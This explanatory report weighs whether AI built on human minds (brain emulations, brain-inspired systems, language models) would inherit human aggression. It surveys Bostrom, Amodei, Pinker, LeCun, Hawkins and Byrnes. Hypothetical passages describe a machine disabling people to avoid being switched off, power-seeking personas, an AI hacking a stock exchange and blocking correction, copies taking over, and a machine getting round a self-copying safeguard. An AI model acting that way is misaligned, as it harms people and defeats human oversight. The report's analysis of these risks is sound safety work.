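# Whether AI systems modelled on human minds would inherit human aggression and threaten humanity

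## What it means to build a machine on the model of a human mind

Artificial intelligence (AI) has borrowed from the human mind since the mid-twentieth century, and for about as long people have worried that a machine modelled on us would share our faults. Humans murder, feud and wage war, so a machine that thinks as they do might turn on the people who made it. Some writers reply that aggression is a separate product of evolution that engineers need not reproduce, or that a humanlike machine would also have human kindness. Others argue that temperament hardly matters. Machines that think faster than people, copy themselves and control more resources could push people aside without ill will, much as modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, who died out roughly 40,000 years ago.

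Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "modelled on a human mind", which covers three different kinds of engineering. Engineers could copy a particular person's brain into software, borrow design principles from brains in general, or train a system on what people write and choose, as companies do to build today's chatbots. A machine can inherit only what its method carries over from humans, and that differs greatly among the three.

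### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. Each running copy is called an emulation, and the process is popularly known as "uploading". Most later work starts from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole brain emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They judged the goal formidable but reachable by extending existing technology, in contrast to artificial intelligence. So far, however, artificial intelligence has advanced further than brain emulation.

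The procedure involves scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the version they think most foreseeable. Technicians image preserved brain tissue finely enough to show single nerve cells and synapses, the contacts through which the cells pass signals. The brain's owner has to be dead, since the usual methods cut the tissue into very thin slices. Software then traces each cell through the images and rebuilds the wiring diagram, or connectome. The diagram can't be run on its own, so modellers give every cell and contact working properties, such as how much input makes the cell fire. Finally, a computer simulates the whole network's activity over time, with a simulated or robotic body attached.

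Nobody yet knows how much detail a copy of a brain needs. Sandberg and Bostrom considered eleven levels, from one equation for a whole population of neurons down to the tracking of individual molecules. Small errors could matter a great deal. Linssen and Koene point out that if the tracing software misses synapses, and synapses store memories, the copied person could have something like amnesia.

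Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use "emulation" only for a model that produces the right behaviour by reproducing the causes inside the brain, at some chosen level of detail. A model that only matches the outward behaviour is a simulation. In principle, then, an emulation would reproduce a person's bad temper along with everything else, even if nobody knows which parts of the brain produce it.

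Existing models fall well short of reproducing a human mind. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems posted a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, cleaned its head and ate, and announced that it had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives the company's figures of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. The brain model came from earlier academic work, *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* by Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024).

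*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes which parts of this model come from a real fly and which the modellers supplied. Only the pattern of connections between neurons and the number of contacts in each connection come from the fly. Each simulated neuron accumulates current, fires at a threshold and resets. The threshold is the same for every neuron because nobody can measure it cell by cell. A separate machine-learning system estimates from the images which chemical each synapse uses. The map contains no information about the strength of a contact, how contacts change with learning, or neuromodulators, the chemicals that alter the behaviour of whole circuits at once. Even so, when the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing cells, activity spread to the motor neuron that extends the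 fly's proboscis. They then tested the model's predictions in living flies by activating the cells it had identified, and some predictions held while others failed.

The missing chemistry matters for aggression because neuromodulators and hormones play a large part in anger and arousal in animals. A copy of the wiring alone might therefore be more or less aggressive than the original.

Researchers are still very far from mapping a whole human brain. The largest complete connectome, published in September 2026, covers the 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. For mammals, researchers have mapped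 only fragments. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 120,000 of the animal's roughly 70 million neurons, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which is 0.00007% of the brain. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked 104 cells.

Simulated brains can be larger than mapped ones because modellers can fill in the wiring by statistical rule. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports that a team using the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku simulated a mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Others have run networks approaching human size, with much simplified neurons, to test whether the hardware can handle them. These simulations are useful tests, but they don't reproduce the brain of any individual mouse or person.

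Forecasts differ on when brains will be emulated. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave three to eight years for full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish, and "likely a few decades" for a human. Eon says it will emulate a mouse within two years. That is hard to believe, because Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that mapping a mouse brain alone would take about five years and $100 million, even if the newest methods work at scale.

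### Borrowing the brain's design

Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, borrows design principles from the brain without copying any particular person's brain. The oldest example is the artificial neural network. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold, and most modern AI descends from networks of such units. Image-recognition systems later copied the layered arrangement of the visual cortex, in which cells in the early layers respond to small patches of a scene. In neuromorphic chips, artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as real neurons do, mainly to save energy.

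A designer who models a machine on the human mind chooses which features to copy. So far designers have wanted efficiency and skill, and they have had no reason to give an image classifier, for example, a circuit for rage. Typical artificial networks rank near the bottom of the scale of biological detail used by Zanichelli and colleagues, because they have only one type of neuron and do not model time. They also lack hormones, a body to defend and ancestors that fought over mates or food.

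That could change if designers copied the brain's motivational machinery, such as fear, attachment or rivalry. They already use one part of it, reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats whatever earned it a reward signal. This has a close counterpart in the brain's dopamine system. But a reward signal is very different from a wish to fight, and how the system behaves depends on what earns the reward.

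In 2026, AI systems loosely modelled on the brain are widespread, while closer imitations remain largely in research. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* notes that the fly does sophisticated computation with few neurons and little energy, and that its architecture could suggest design principles.

### Learning from what people write and choose

A language model is an AI system that developers first train to predict human-written text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. An agent answers questions and also carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Of the three routes, this is the only one widely used to produce something that talks and acts like a person. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples.

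Developers first train the system on an enormous collection of text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and its internal numbers are then adjusted to make the one that actually came next more probable. After many repetitions, it can continue almost any kind of writing. Developers then show it examples of good answers, collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and adjust it towards the preferred kind. They also train more recent models on tasks with a checkable result, such as writing a program that must pass its tests. This training rewards success whether or not a human would have approached the task the same way, so some of a finished model's behaviour doesn't come from people.

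The model learns from a record of human behaviour, mostly verbal. The record includes threats, war memoirs and revenge plots, but also apologies, peace treaties and a large amount of text unrelated to conflict, such as recipes. It does not include the brains that produced the writing or anything the writers never wrote down.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the gap between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make something up, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Writing can also be a misleading guide to temper, since a person who is violent at home may sound patient in a diary, and plenty of gentle people write murder mysteries. Only experiments on the models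 can settle whether one that has learned to write angry sentences has also acquired a disposition to act on them.

AI systems can learn from recordings of human brain activity as well as from writing. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The model would learn patterns of brain activity much as a language model learns patterns of text. It would not be an emulation, because scans of this kind do not resolve single neurons and the model would not reproduce anyone's neural wiring.

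### Aggression, dominance and indifference

In this report, aggression means behaviour intended to harm or subdue another, whatever feeling accompanies it. Psychologists commonly distinguish two forms. Reactive aggression is an emotional attack in response to a threat or provocation, like a punch thrown after an insult. Proactive aggression is a planned attack made to achieve a goal, like a killing by a hired killer, who may feel nothing towards the victim.

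A dominance drive is a motive to rank above or control others for its own sake. It often leads to aggression, but either can occur without the other. Some people gain rank through charm, and a cornered animal fights without caring about rank. A dominance drive also differs from the pursuit of power as an instrumental goal. Instrumental goals, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, are pursued because they help with many other aims. A machine might seek control of a power station because its work needs electricity, without any drive to outrank others.

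Hostility is a wish that another should suffer or lose, while indifference is a lack of concern either way. Indifference is often safe among people of roughly equal strength, but it can be deadly when one party is stronger. A company that dams a valley drowns the animals in their burrows, though nobody at the company wishes them harm. A related process in ecology is competitive exclusion, in which one population can disappear without any fighting because another uses the same limited resources more effectively.

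Indifference can also lead to aggression. Suppose a machine concluded that people were about to switch it off, and disabled them first so that it could finish its task. This would be proactive aggression by the definition above, because the machine planned to subdue them, even though it felt no anger and had no desire to rule. If the same machine bought up all the farmland for its data centres and people starved, the harm would not be aggression, because the machine had not planned to subdue anyone.

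### Two questions and four views

This debate often confuses whether a machine modelled on a human mind would be aggressive with whether it would need to be aggressive to harm us. Showing that the machine would not be aggressive is reassuring only if it could not harm us without aggression.

The *inheritance argument* is the claim that a machine modelled on human minds would be dangerous because it would inherit human aggression. The *advantage argument* is the claim that speed, numbers and resources could make machines dangerous whatever their temperament. Two other positions are more hopeful. One is that aggression is separable from intelligence, so engineers can leave it out. The other is that human likeness is itself a protection. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) presents emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being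 based directly on human brains". Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend.

| View | Would the machine be aggressive? | Would it need to be, to harm us? |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance argument | Yes, because human aggression comes with the human model | Usually assumes so; aggression is the danger it describes |
| Aggression is separable | No, unless someone copies it or builds it in | Largely yes; without a drive to dominate, a machine has little reason to attack |
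| Human likeness brings kindness | Less than feared, because empathy and conscience come too | Not necessarily, but a machine that cares about people would also avoid careless harm |
| Advantage argument | Perhaps, perhaps not | No |

The argument that machines would inherit human aggression looks strongest for a faithful emulation of a person's brain, which would contain whatever made that person lose their temper. It looks weakest for a chip that copies only the brain's energy efficiency. Language models are harder to place because they learn from human conduct but have none of the biology behind it.

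## The case that copied human minds would bring human aggression with them

The inheritance argument is that people are capable of cruelty and conquest because of something in their brains, so a faithful copy of a brain would keep that capacity. A system trained on human writing might also pick it up, because people have written about cruelty and conquest at length. The machine could also be more powerful than any single person, with fewer people able to restrain it. On this view, it could do what the worst humans have done on a larger scale.

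Writers mostly raise inherited aggression as a caveat to the suggestion that emulations would be safer than other AI because they would be human. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk she prepared with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon listed as an advantage of emulations that "they have our values". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) She then added that this had its downsides, and showed a picture of marching soldiers. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, expresses the same reservation in its profile of whole brain emulation. It says that an emulation would probably have motives similar to the original person's, but that people "can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel".

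Human selfishness alone might be enough to make a copied mind dangerous. Chatham House's *Combining AI’s Power with Self-centered Human Nature Could Be Dangerous* (2019) treats humanlike robots taking over the world as a distraction. It identifies the real threat as a rapidly self-improving machine intelligence joined to human self-interest, perhaps in an upload or a cyborg.

### What the copy would want

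In *Pursuant to Last Post’s Comment Thread about Machine Suffering…* (2012), the science-fiction novelist Peter Watts argued that a good model of a whole brain would behave much as the original did, "and now you're talking about an AI with wants and needs". He considered this an exception among AI systems, because he thought fear and desire come from brain structures that evolved over millions of years. He argued that an AI without those structures, however intelligent, would not fear for its life and so would have no reason to fight for it.

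This argument supports the claim that a copied mind would have human motives, but not that it would be dangerous. An emulation of a mild-tempered accountant would have her fear of death, her pride and her dislikes, but also her mild temper. Copying alone would not make her more aggressive. For the emulation to be dangerous, something would have to change after the scan, or the engineers would have to scan someone who was already dangerous.

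The most obvious change would be in the emulation's surroundings. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily survive in a "weird, alien digital environment". The emulation would wake without its old body, or with a simulated one that felt wrong. It might also run much faster than people do, and Salamon talked of speeds a hundred or a thousand times human. At a thousand times, waiting one minute for someone outside to answer a question would feel like nearly 17 hours. Solitary confinement is probably the closest human experience, though it is still quite different.

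Operators could soften this by running an emulation in real time, so that it can take part in the society outside. A Gizmodo report on Anders Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation raises the question of whether emulations should have a right to live this way. Operators could also run several emulations together at the same speed so that they have company. But slowing an emulation down would remove much of the reason for building it.

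Nobody has emulated a person, so there is no evidence of how a mind would react to being emulated. Emulation could even make someone calmer. An emulated person would never go hungry, need not feel pain, and might lose interest in much of what people fight about.

Owners could also alter the mind directly. Salamon warned that "once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast". She also pointed to an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Future of Human Evolution*, about a world in which engineers can build job skills without the traits that usually accompany them. In that world, if a copy worked longer hours without its attachment to its family, its employer would have a reason to remove the attachment, and competitors would have a reason to do the same with their copies. The result might be dangerous, but the danger would come more from the editing than from the person who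 was copied.

### Whose brain to scan

Because scanning usually destroys the brain, the first people to be emulated will be those who have died or are willing to die. Volunteers are probably more tolerant of risk than most people, and anyone who likes the idea of existing as a million copies may have unusually high self-regard. The company paying for the work would want someone productive and driven. None of this makes the subject violent, but the first emulations are unlikely to be copies of an average person.

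Screening the people to be scanned would help, but talent and a steady career are weak evidence of a safe temperament. Two examples come from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), an essay on AI risk by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefence researcher. Amodei mentions them as rare exceptions, since people able to kill on a large scale seldom want to, but judged by their credentials, both might have looked like good candidates.

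Copying a person with a cruel streak would matter more than hiring one, because every copy would start out with the same trait. Salamon described "clans" of copies of a single upload that could take over by economic means or by hacking. Copies of one person might cooperate more easily than strangers do.

Unlike an ordinary employer, the people choosing could start an emulation from the same saved state again and again and watch how it behaved in hundreds of situations. Salamon thought that such testing, together with carefully limited roles, could make emulations far more predictable than people have ever been. But it is hard to find out how somebody behaves with real power without giving them some, and a clever subject might guess that it was being tested.

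Early copies might also be damaged. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warned that flawed scans could produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Choosing a kind and patient person to copy would help little if the scan lost whatever made them patient.

### A mind that somebody owns

Even a gentle person may attack someone who is trying to kill them, which is called reactive aggression. An emulation might routinely face threats of this kind. Gizmodo lists copying, editing, instant erasure, bootlegging and disputes over who owns the brain scan among the things that could happen to one. A thief would control what happened to a stolen copy, and Eckersley and Sandberg's (2014) advice on whether to develop the technology openly depends on how secure the computers are.

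Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma and follow the attempt to make her safe. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds her from scans of thousands of volunteers, setting many of her parameters to the average across their brains. At first she is barely coherent. After the computational equivalent of several million years of brain activity, her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and she can think clearly only after about another million years' worth of trial and error. The company's safety methods include confinement, surveillance and changes to her goals. These are standard ideas in AI safety, but here the company is applying them to somebody who is probably conscious.

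Bradley and Saad are concerned with the wrongs done to Emma, and their argument doesn't depend on her taking revenge. The inheritance argument adds that she might. A human treated this way would have good reason to hate the people responsible, and a mind with human motives might well hate them too. Emma is also a composite, so we can't infer much about how she would behave from any volunteer's record of good behaviour.

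Owners might try to stop a grievance from building up by restarting the emulation every morning from a saved copy. Salamon mentioned rebooting from disk, and joked that Big Brother could use it to keep a person's goals arranged in a particular way. But people who volunteer for scanning will probably have read about such practices beforehand, and their copies would wake up remembering what they had read. Restarting might work on a copy of someone who had never heard of it.

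Decent treatment is the more obvious remedy. Sandberg told Live Science that, even if we doubt whether emulated people feel anything, it is better to assume they do and treat them well. He was making a moral point, but the same policy would remove one motive for violence. An emulation with a right not to be confined, edited or deleted would have less to resent, but people would have fewer ways to stop it if it turned out to be dangerous.

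### Partial copies

Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap to brain emulation, argued in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that work on emulation could lead to brain-inspired AI first, and that this would probably be bad. A laboratory that learns how part of the brain works can build a new machine that works the same way long before anyone can copy a whole person.

Katja Grace summarises Nick Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), written for a reading group on his book *Superintelligence*. A system may need to copy the human mind more exactly to inherit human values than to do useful work. Developers can easily check whether a half-finished system solves engineering problems, and customers will pay for one that does. A conscience is much harder to check for and less profitable. The system might therefore go on sale with a person's skill at planning and persuasion but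 without the guilt and sympathy that keep most people from harming others.

Gaps in the brain data make this more likely. If modellers fill the gaps by training the system until it performs well, the added parts may not work the way a human's do. The modellers might also succeed without understanding why, because they took the basic design from nature.

Bostrom did not assume that a full copy of a human mind would be good. As Grace summarises him, people are often not very nice, and it isn't clear that human nature is a desirable template. With a full emulation, we at least know roughly how humans behave, but that knowledge becomes less useful once somebody modifies the emulation.

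Others dispute parts of this. According to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research would not necessarily speed up other AI much, since it may be possible to copy a brain without better understanding its algorithms. *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* challenges the claim that brain-inspired AI is inherently more dangerous than other kinds, and argues that comparisons with human behaviour give engineers a useful way to anticipate what such a system might do.

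Bostrom's point also supports the inheritance argument less than it first appears to, because engineers who leave out sympathy may well leave out anger and jealousy too. Such a machine could be extremely dangerous because of its indifference. It would show inherited aggression only if the engineers had copied a drive such as rivalry without whatever keeps it in check.

### What a language model reads

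Any aggression a language model inherits has to come through its training text, because it has no copied brain. To predict the next line of a ransom note, a model has to capture something of how kidnappers threaten people. To continue a spy novel, it has to predict what a liar would say to keep a lie going. Developers then tell the finished system that it is an AI, and human writing includes many stories about AIs rebelling.

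Amodei takes this possibility seriously. He holds that models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", while learning to predict text, and that researchers believe later training mostly selects among them. A model could learn from science fiction to expect AIs to turn on humanity, and act on that expectation. It could also seek power simply because it had a power-hungry personality, much as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind more than what the mastermind is trying to achieve. Amodei also suggests that a model might decide humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

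Human writing is also full of prisoners, servants and slaves who turn on their masters. A language model could act out their grievances without having suffered anything itself.

The makers of an emulation could choose to scan a gentle person, and the emulation would contain only that person. Developers have no real equivalent to that choice when they train a model on a large share of everything people have written, because the model then has material for almost any character, including the worst. They can filter the text, and they rely on later training to determine which character appears. Amodei thinks this process can go wrong without anyone noticing during testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances.

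Amodei does not think disaster is inevitable, or even probable on theoretical grounds alone. He runs Anthropic, which sells these systems, so his reassurances call for some caution, though he also describes worrying behaviour by the company's own models. His proposed defence relies on the same process as the danger, because if villains in the training text can shape a model, good characters presumably can too. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the character it should have, and Amodei compares this to a child learning from the virtues of fictional heroes.

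### Most people never kill

The inheritance argument is weakest where it infers what a particular copy would do from what humans are capable of. Nearly everyone could be violent in some situation, but most people never kill anyone. A copy of an ordinary person should be no more likely to kill than the original, provided it is treated reasonably.

The usual reply is that there could be very many copies. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 would attempt some grave harm as an emulation. The chance that a single copy is dangerous is then 0.001%, which many people would accept. If there are *n* copies of different people, each with an independent chance *p* of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a million copies, this chance is 99.995%, and we should expect about ten dangerous ones.

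The formula doesn't apply to a million copies of the same person, because they would all start with the same character. The table compares three ways of making a million copies, using the same invented figure and assuming that all copies of a given person turn out alike.

| How the million copies are made | Chance that any are dangerous | Likely number if any are |
|---|---|---|
| One copy each of a million people | 99.995% | About 10 |
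| A thousand copies each of a thousand people | About 1% | 1,000 |
| A million copies of one person | 0.001% | 1,000,000 |

The average number of dangerous copies is ten in every case. If one person is copied many times, it is very unlikely that any copy will be dangerous, but if one is, they all will be, with nobody else in the population to oppose them. Real copies would become less alike as they had different experiences, so the actual risk would be somewhere between that of identical copies and that of copies of different people.

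Copies of a language model are in a similar position, since they share one trained network but receive different instructions. Amodei imagines a "country" of 50 million AI geniuses and worries that their faults would be correlated, because companies use broadly similar training methods and most systems may end up deriving from a handful of base models.

If a million different people were copied, about 999,990 of the copies would mean no harm, and they would be as fast and clever as the other ten. Human societies already rely on a peaceful majority to restrain the rest. Amodei doubts that this would always be enough, because some technologies favour the attacker. He worries most about biological weapons, which are very destructive and hard to defend against.

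A few very powerful copies could be as dangerous as many weak ones. Today, people who know how to make a plague usually have careers and a lot to lose, while most people who would like to kill at random lack the skill. A copy running at a thousand times human speed could do a year of study in under nine hours, so lack of knowledge would no longer hold back the rare copy that wanted to do harm. If that copy also ran a power grid or an army, even a very small chance of malice would be hard to accept.

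The figure of one in 100,000 is a guess, and crime statistics couldn't give a much better one, because they describe people who have bodies, live among neighbours and are policed. If isolation or the threat of deletion made each person ten times more likely to turn dangerous, the chance of trouble from a thousand people copied a thousand times each would rise from about 1% to about 9.5%. Careful selection and decent treatment might instead lower the chance tenfold.

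## The case that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate

The inheritance argument holds only if the machine would acquire human motives along with human abilities. Some psychologists and computer scientists doubt that it would. They think people expect intelligent machines to be hostile because humans, the most intelligent animals they know, are violent, and people wrongly attribute that violence to intelligence itself.

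### Ability and ambition

The best-known version of this view comes from Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, who wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015) that stories about AI takeovers project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of attaining a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something". For example, engineers who build a machine to predict epidemics do not need to give it human drives such as the desire for a mate.

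Pinker explained in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) that the human brain combines reasoning with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which is competitive. An engineer who builds a reasoning machine can leave those goals out.

Pinker also remarked in 2015 that technology prophets seldom imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocent people or rule the world. The remark is flippant, but the difference between the sexes is some of the best evidence for his view. Women are as intelligent as men but commit far fewer murders, so greater intelligence isn't what makes men more violent.

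This is good evidence that intelligence can exist without aggression, but we can't infer from it what any particular machine will want. By the same reasoning, intelligence doesn't bring a wish to be kind or obedient either.

That causes a problem for Pinker when he addresses another fear, that an AI would follow an instruction literally, with disastrous results. For example, an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He counts interpreting a speaker's intentions and balancing conflicting goals as part of intelligence.

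Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI is likely to wipe out humanity, agree that it would understand us. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they say their worry is that it "won't care what we want, not that it won't know". Pinker's own distinction between ability and desire supports them here, since a con artist can understand his victims' wishes very well without caring about them.

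### Elephants and orangutans

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, AI researcher Yann LeCun and neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that intelligence, like horns or claws, helps an animal survive but doesn't make it want to dominate. Natural selection produced such drives separately, as instincts that even the simplest animals have. Our ancestors were social and often violent primates, and intelligence helped individuals among them gain rank and have more offspring, so we easily confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. AI systems didn't go through natural selection and so never had to evolve a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador conclude that an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

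LeCun and Zador suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, which are among the most intelligent animals, we might see more easily that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. Males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, since only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and the females don't seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

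Comparing the sexes is more useful than comparing species, because male and female elephants have much the same kind of brain but differ greatly in how much they fight. Still, these are a few observations about two kinds of animal, and they concern only dominance. An elephant with no interest in rank may charge a person who comes too close to her calf. LeCun and Zador would reply that a machine has no calf and no fear of death, so their case depends on machines lacking a survival instinct.

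A machine could acquire something similar in other ways. Training is also a kind of selection, since it strengthens rewarded behaviour, and developers keep the models that perform well and drop the rest. This selection may well favour persistence, though not an urge to fight over mates. A machine that has to keep running to finish its work has an instrumental reason to avoid being switched off.

A psychologist argued in *Irrational AI-nxiety* (Quillette, 2017) that aggression is too complicated to appear by accident. In this view, natural selection built it over thousands or millions of years, and it lasts only while it is useful. Pandas descend from the same predator as dogs and other bears, but they lost much of its ferocity without becoming stupid. The psychologist prefers dogs as a model for AI, because people bred them to be tamer and, in some respects, smarter.

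The comparison with dogs is fair, but people have also bred dogs to guard and to fight, and a buyer who wants an aggressive machine can likewise pay for one. LeCun and Zador accept this and say someone will almost certainly turn AI into a weapon, but they expect robots used in war to remain under human command.

### Copying the map without the drives

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer and later co-founded the brain-research company Numenta, proposes a way to build an intelligent machine without human drives. He begins with the neocortex, the wrinkled outer sheet of the brain, which he credits with nearly everything we think of as intelligence, including language, mathematics and engineering.

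He thinks the neocortex does this by learning a model of what things in the world look like, where they are and how they behave. In *Jeff Hawkins*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview about the book, he described the sheet as about 150,000 small columns, each of which learns its own models. Connections between the columns let them settle on a single answer, for example that the object on the table is a water bottle. The circuitry looks much the same everywhere, so Hawkins believes engineers can work out its principles and copy them.

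The drives come from older parts of the brain. Suppose these areas make a person hungry, and the model in the neocortex contains two places that had food in the past, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The neocortex represents the tigers without fear. The older areas produce the fear by releasing stress chemicals in response to the idea of a tiger, and the person decides against crossing the field.

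Hawkins would copy the neocortex and leave out the older parts of the brain. He compares the result to a map, which people can use for good or ill but has no goals of its own. Designers would then give the copy a physical or virtual body and add goals and safeguards. His example of a safeguard is automatic braking in a car that otherwise obeys the driver but stops when it detects an obstacle.

Neuroscientists dispute whether brains divide so neatly. Even if they do, the proposal applies only to brain-inspired AI, because a whole brain emulation would include the older areas. Hawkins doesn't expect uploading within a hundred years, though he allows that it might happen within a thousand. He also thinks it would require copying the entire body.

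### What Hawkins concedes

Hawkins told Fridman that he was "totally worried" about AI, and that people could apply it in ways whose consequences they don't understand. He denies only that an intelligent machine would form its own purposes and ignore ours.

Hawkins considers self-replication the most serious danger. A virus needs no intelligence to kill a great many people, because it can copy itself, and anything that copies itself can evolve. Hawkins said nobody should ever build a self-replicating AI system. When Fridman objected that companies would find such systems profitable, Hawkins answered that governments would have to regulate them. He also doubted that anyone would build a factory that could make new factories, including the whole supply chain, within a hundred years.

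That is reassuring about robots, but software is much easier to copy than a factory. To copy itself, a program needs only a computer to run on and access to its own files. Hawkins's warning also covers replication in the virtual world, but his hundred-year estimate doesn't.

### The dispute with Sam Harris

In July 2021 Hawkins discussed these risks with the writer and podcaster Sam Harris, who disagreed with him (Harris, 2021, *The Future of Intelligence*). According to Datadoodle's *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account of the conversation, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers wouldn't understand what was happening inside them. He thought that much complexity must create countless ways to cause a disaster by accident, despite everyone's best efforts.

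Hawkins replied that there was a risk, but not an existential one. He said that people who worry about extinction "don't understand what intelligence is", and confuse how humans have treated animals and each other with how a machine would behave. He added that engineers could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that". The listener objected that people say this about their own culture until its norms break down.

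Hawkins told Fridman that he objected to Harris's argument because it rested on an "intuition" that something would go wrong. Hawkins said he was describing a machine he understood well enough to know what it would do. He compared it to a computer, which can run software its designers never imagined but can't decide to add another register (a small store inside the processor) to its own hardware.

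The two men were partly arguing about different machines. Hawkins may be right about a machine he designed himself, part by part. But developers of language models understand the training procedure far better than the network it produces, so Harris's worry fits today's systems better. Fridman made the related point that engineers understood how early social media recommendation algorithms worked, but not how they would affect society once millions of people used them.

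Hawkins doesn't regard today's systems as intelligent in his sense. *AI Isn't Intelligent*, Life With Machines' notice for a more recent interview, gives his view that deep learning, the method behind language models, is only fancy pattern matching. He still expects a machine built on the brain's principles to surpass human intelligence eventually. His reassurance therefore concerns machines that nobody has built yet.

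### Somebody has to supply the goals

Steve Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, mainly on brain algorithms, agrees with much of Hawkins's account of the brain but thinks Hawkins reaches his conclusion about risk much too quickly. Like Hawkins, he divides the brain into two parts, but he divides it differently. The learning subsystem, which includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of several other structures, starts without any knowledge, like an untrained neural network, and becomes useful with experience. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, pushes the learning subsystem towards plans that win allies and away from plans that lead to an encounter with a lion.

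Byrnes accepts that a learner has no goals of its own, but he objects that people will want to give it some. Hawkins himself remarks that nobody would want to send robotic construction workers to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day. So the designers have to write a steering program, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write one that is reliably safe.

The difficulty is that the steering program must be fairly simple. If it modelled the world as well as the learner does, it would need motives too, and the designers would face the same problem again. Suppose the robots on Mars need an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that the robots don't have. The steering program has no concept of a lubricant. It can only assign values to patterns of activity in the learner, working backwards from the goal. It assigns a high value to a finished colony, so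 if the learner's plan uses an oxygen machine to get to a colony, it assigns a high value to "oxygen machine" too, and eventually to "lubricant" by the same process.

This can fail in two ways. The designers may write a rule that doesn't match what they want. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company under the rule that a higher share price is good. It makes sound business decisions for a year or so, and meanwhile works out how to hack the stock exchange and prevent anyone from undoing the damage. Or the rule may be fine, but the values the machine stores along the way may drift from those the rule would assign to the actual results.

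Byrnes takes his example of drift from Hawkins's own book, which describes how the neocortex can override the old brain. Hawkins favours this because he would like people to be ruled less by an evolutionary heritage that sometimes rewarded murder and rape. But if a human neocortex can learn to override the drives that evolution gave it, an artificial one might learn to override the drives that Hawkins gives it.

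Safeguards have a similar weakness. A program that blocks a machine from copying its own code will work as long as the machine doesn't try to get past it. But a machine that wants to copy itself will look for a way around the program, which is far less intelligent than the machine. A machine that approved of the safeguard would repair it when it broke, but engineers would first have to know how to instil that approval.

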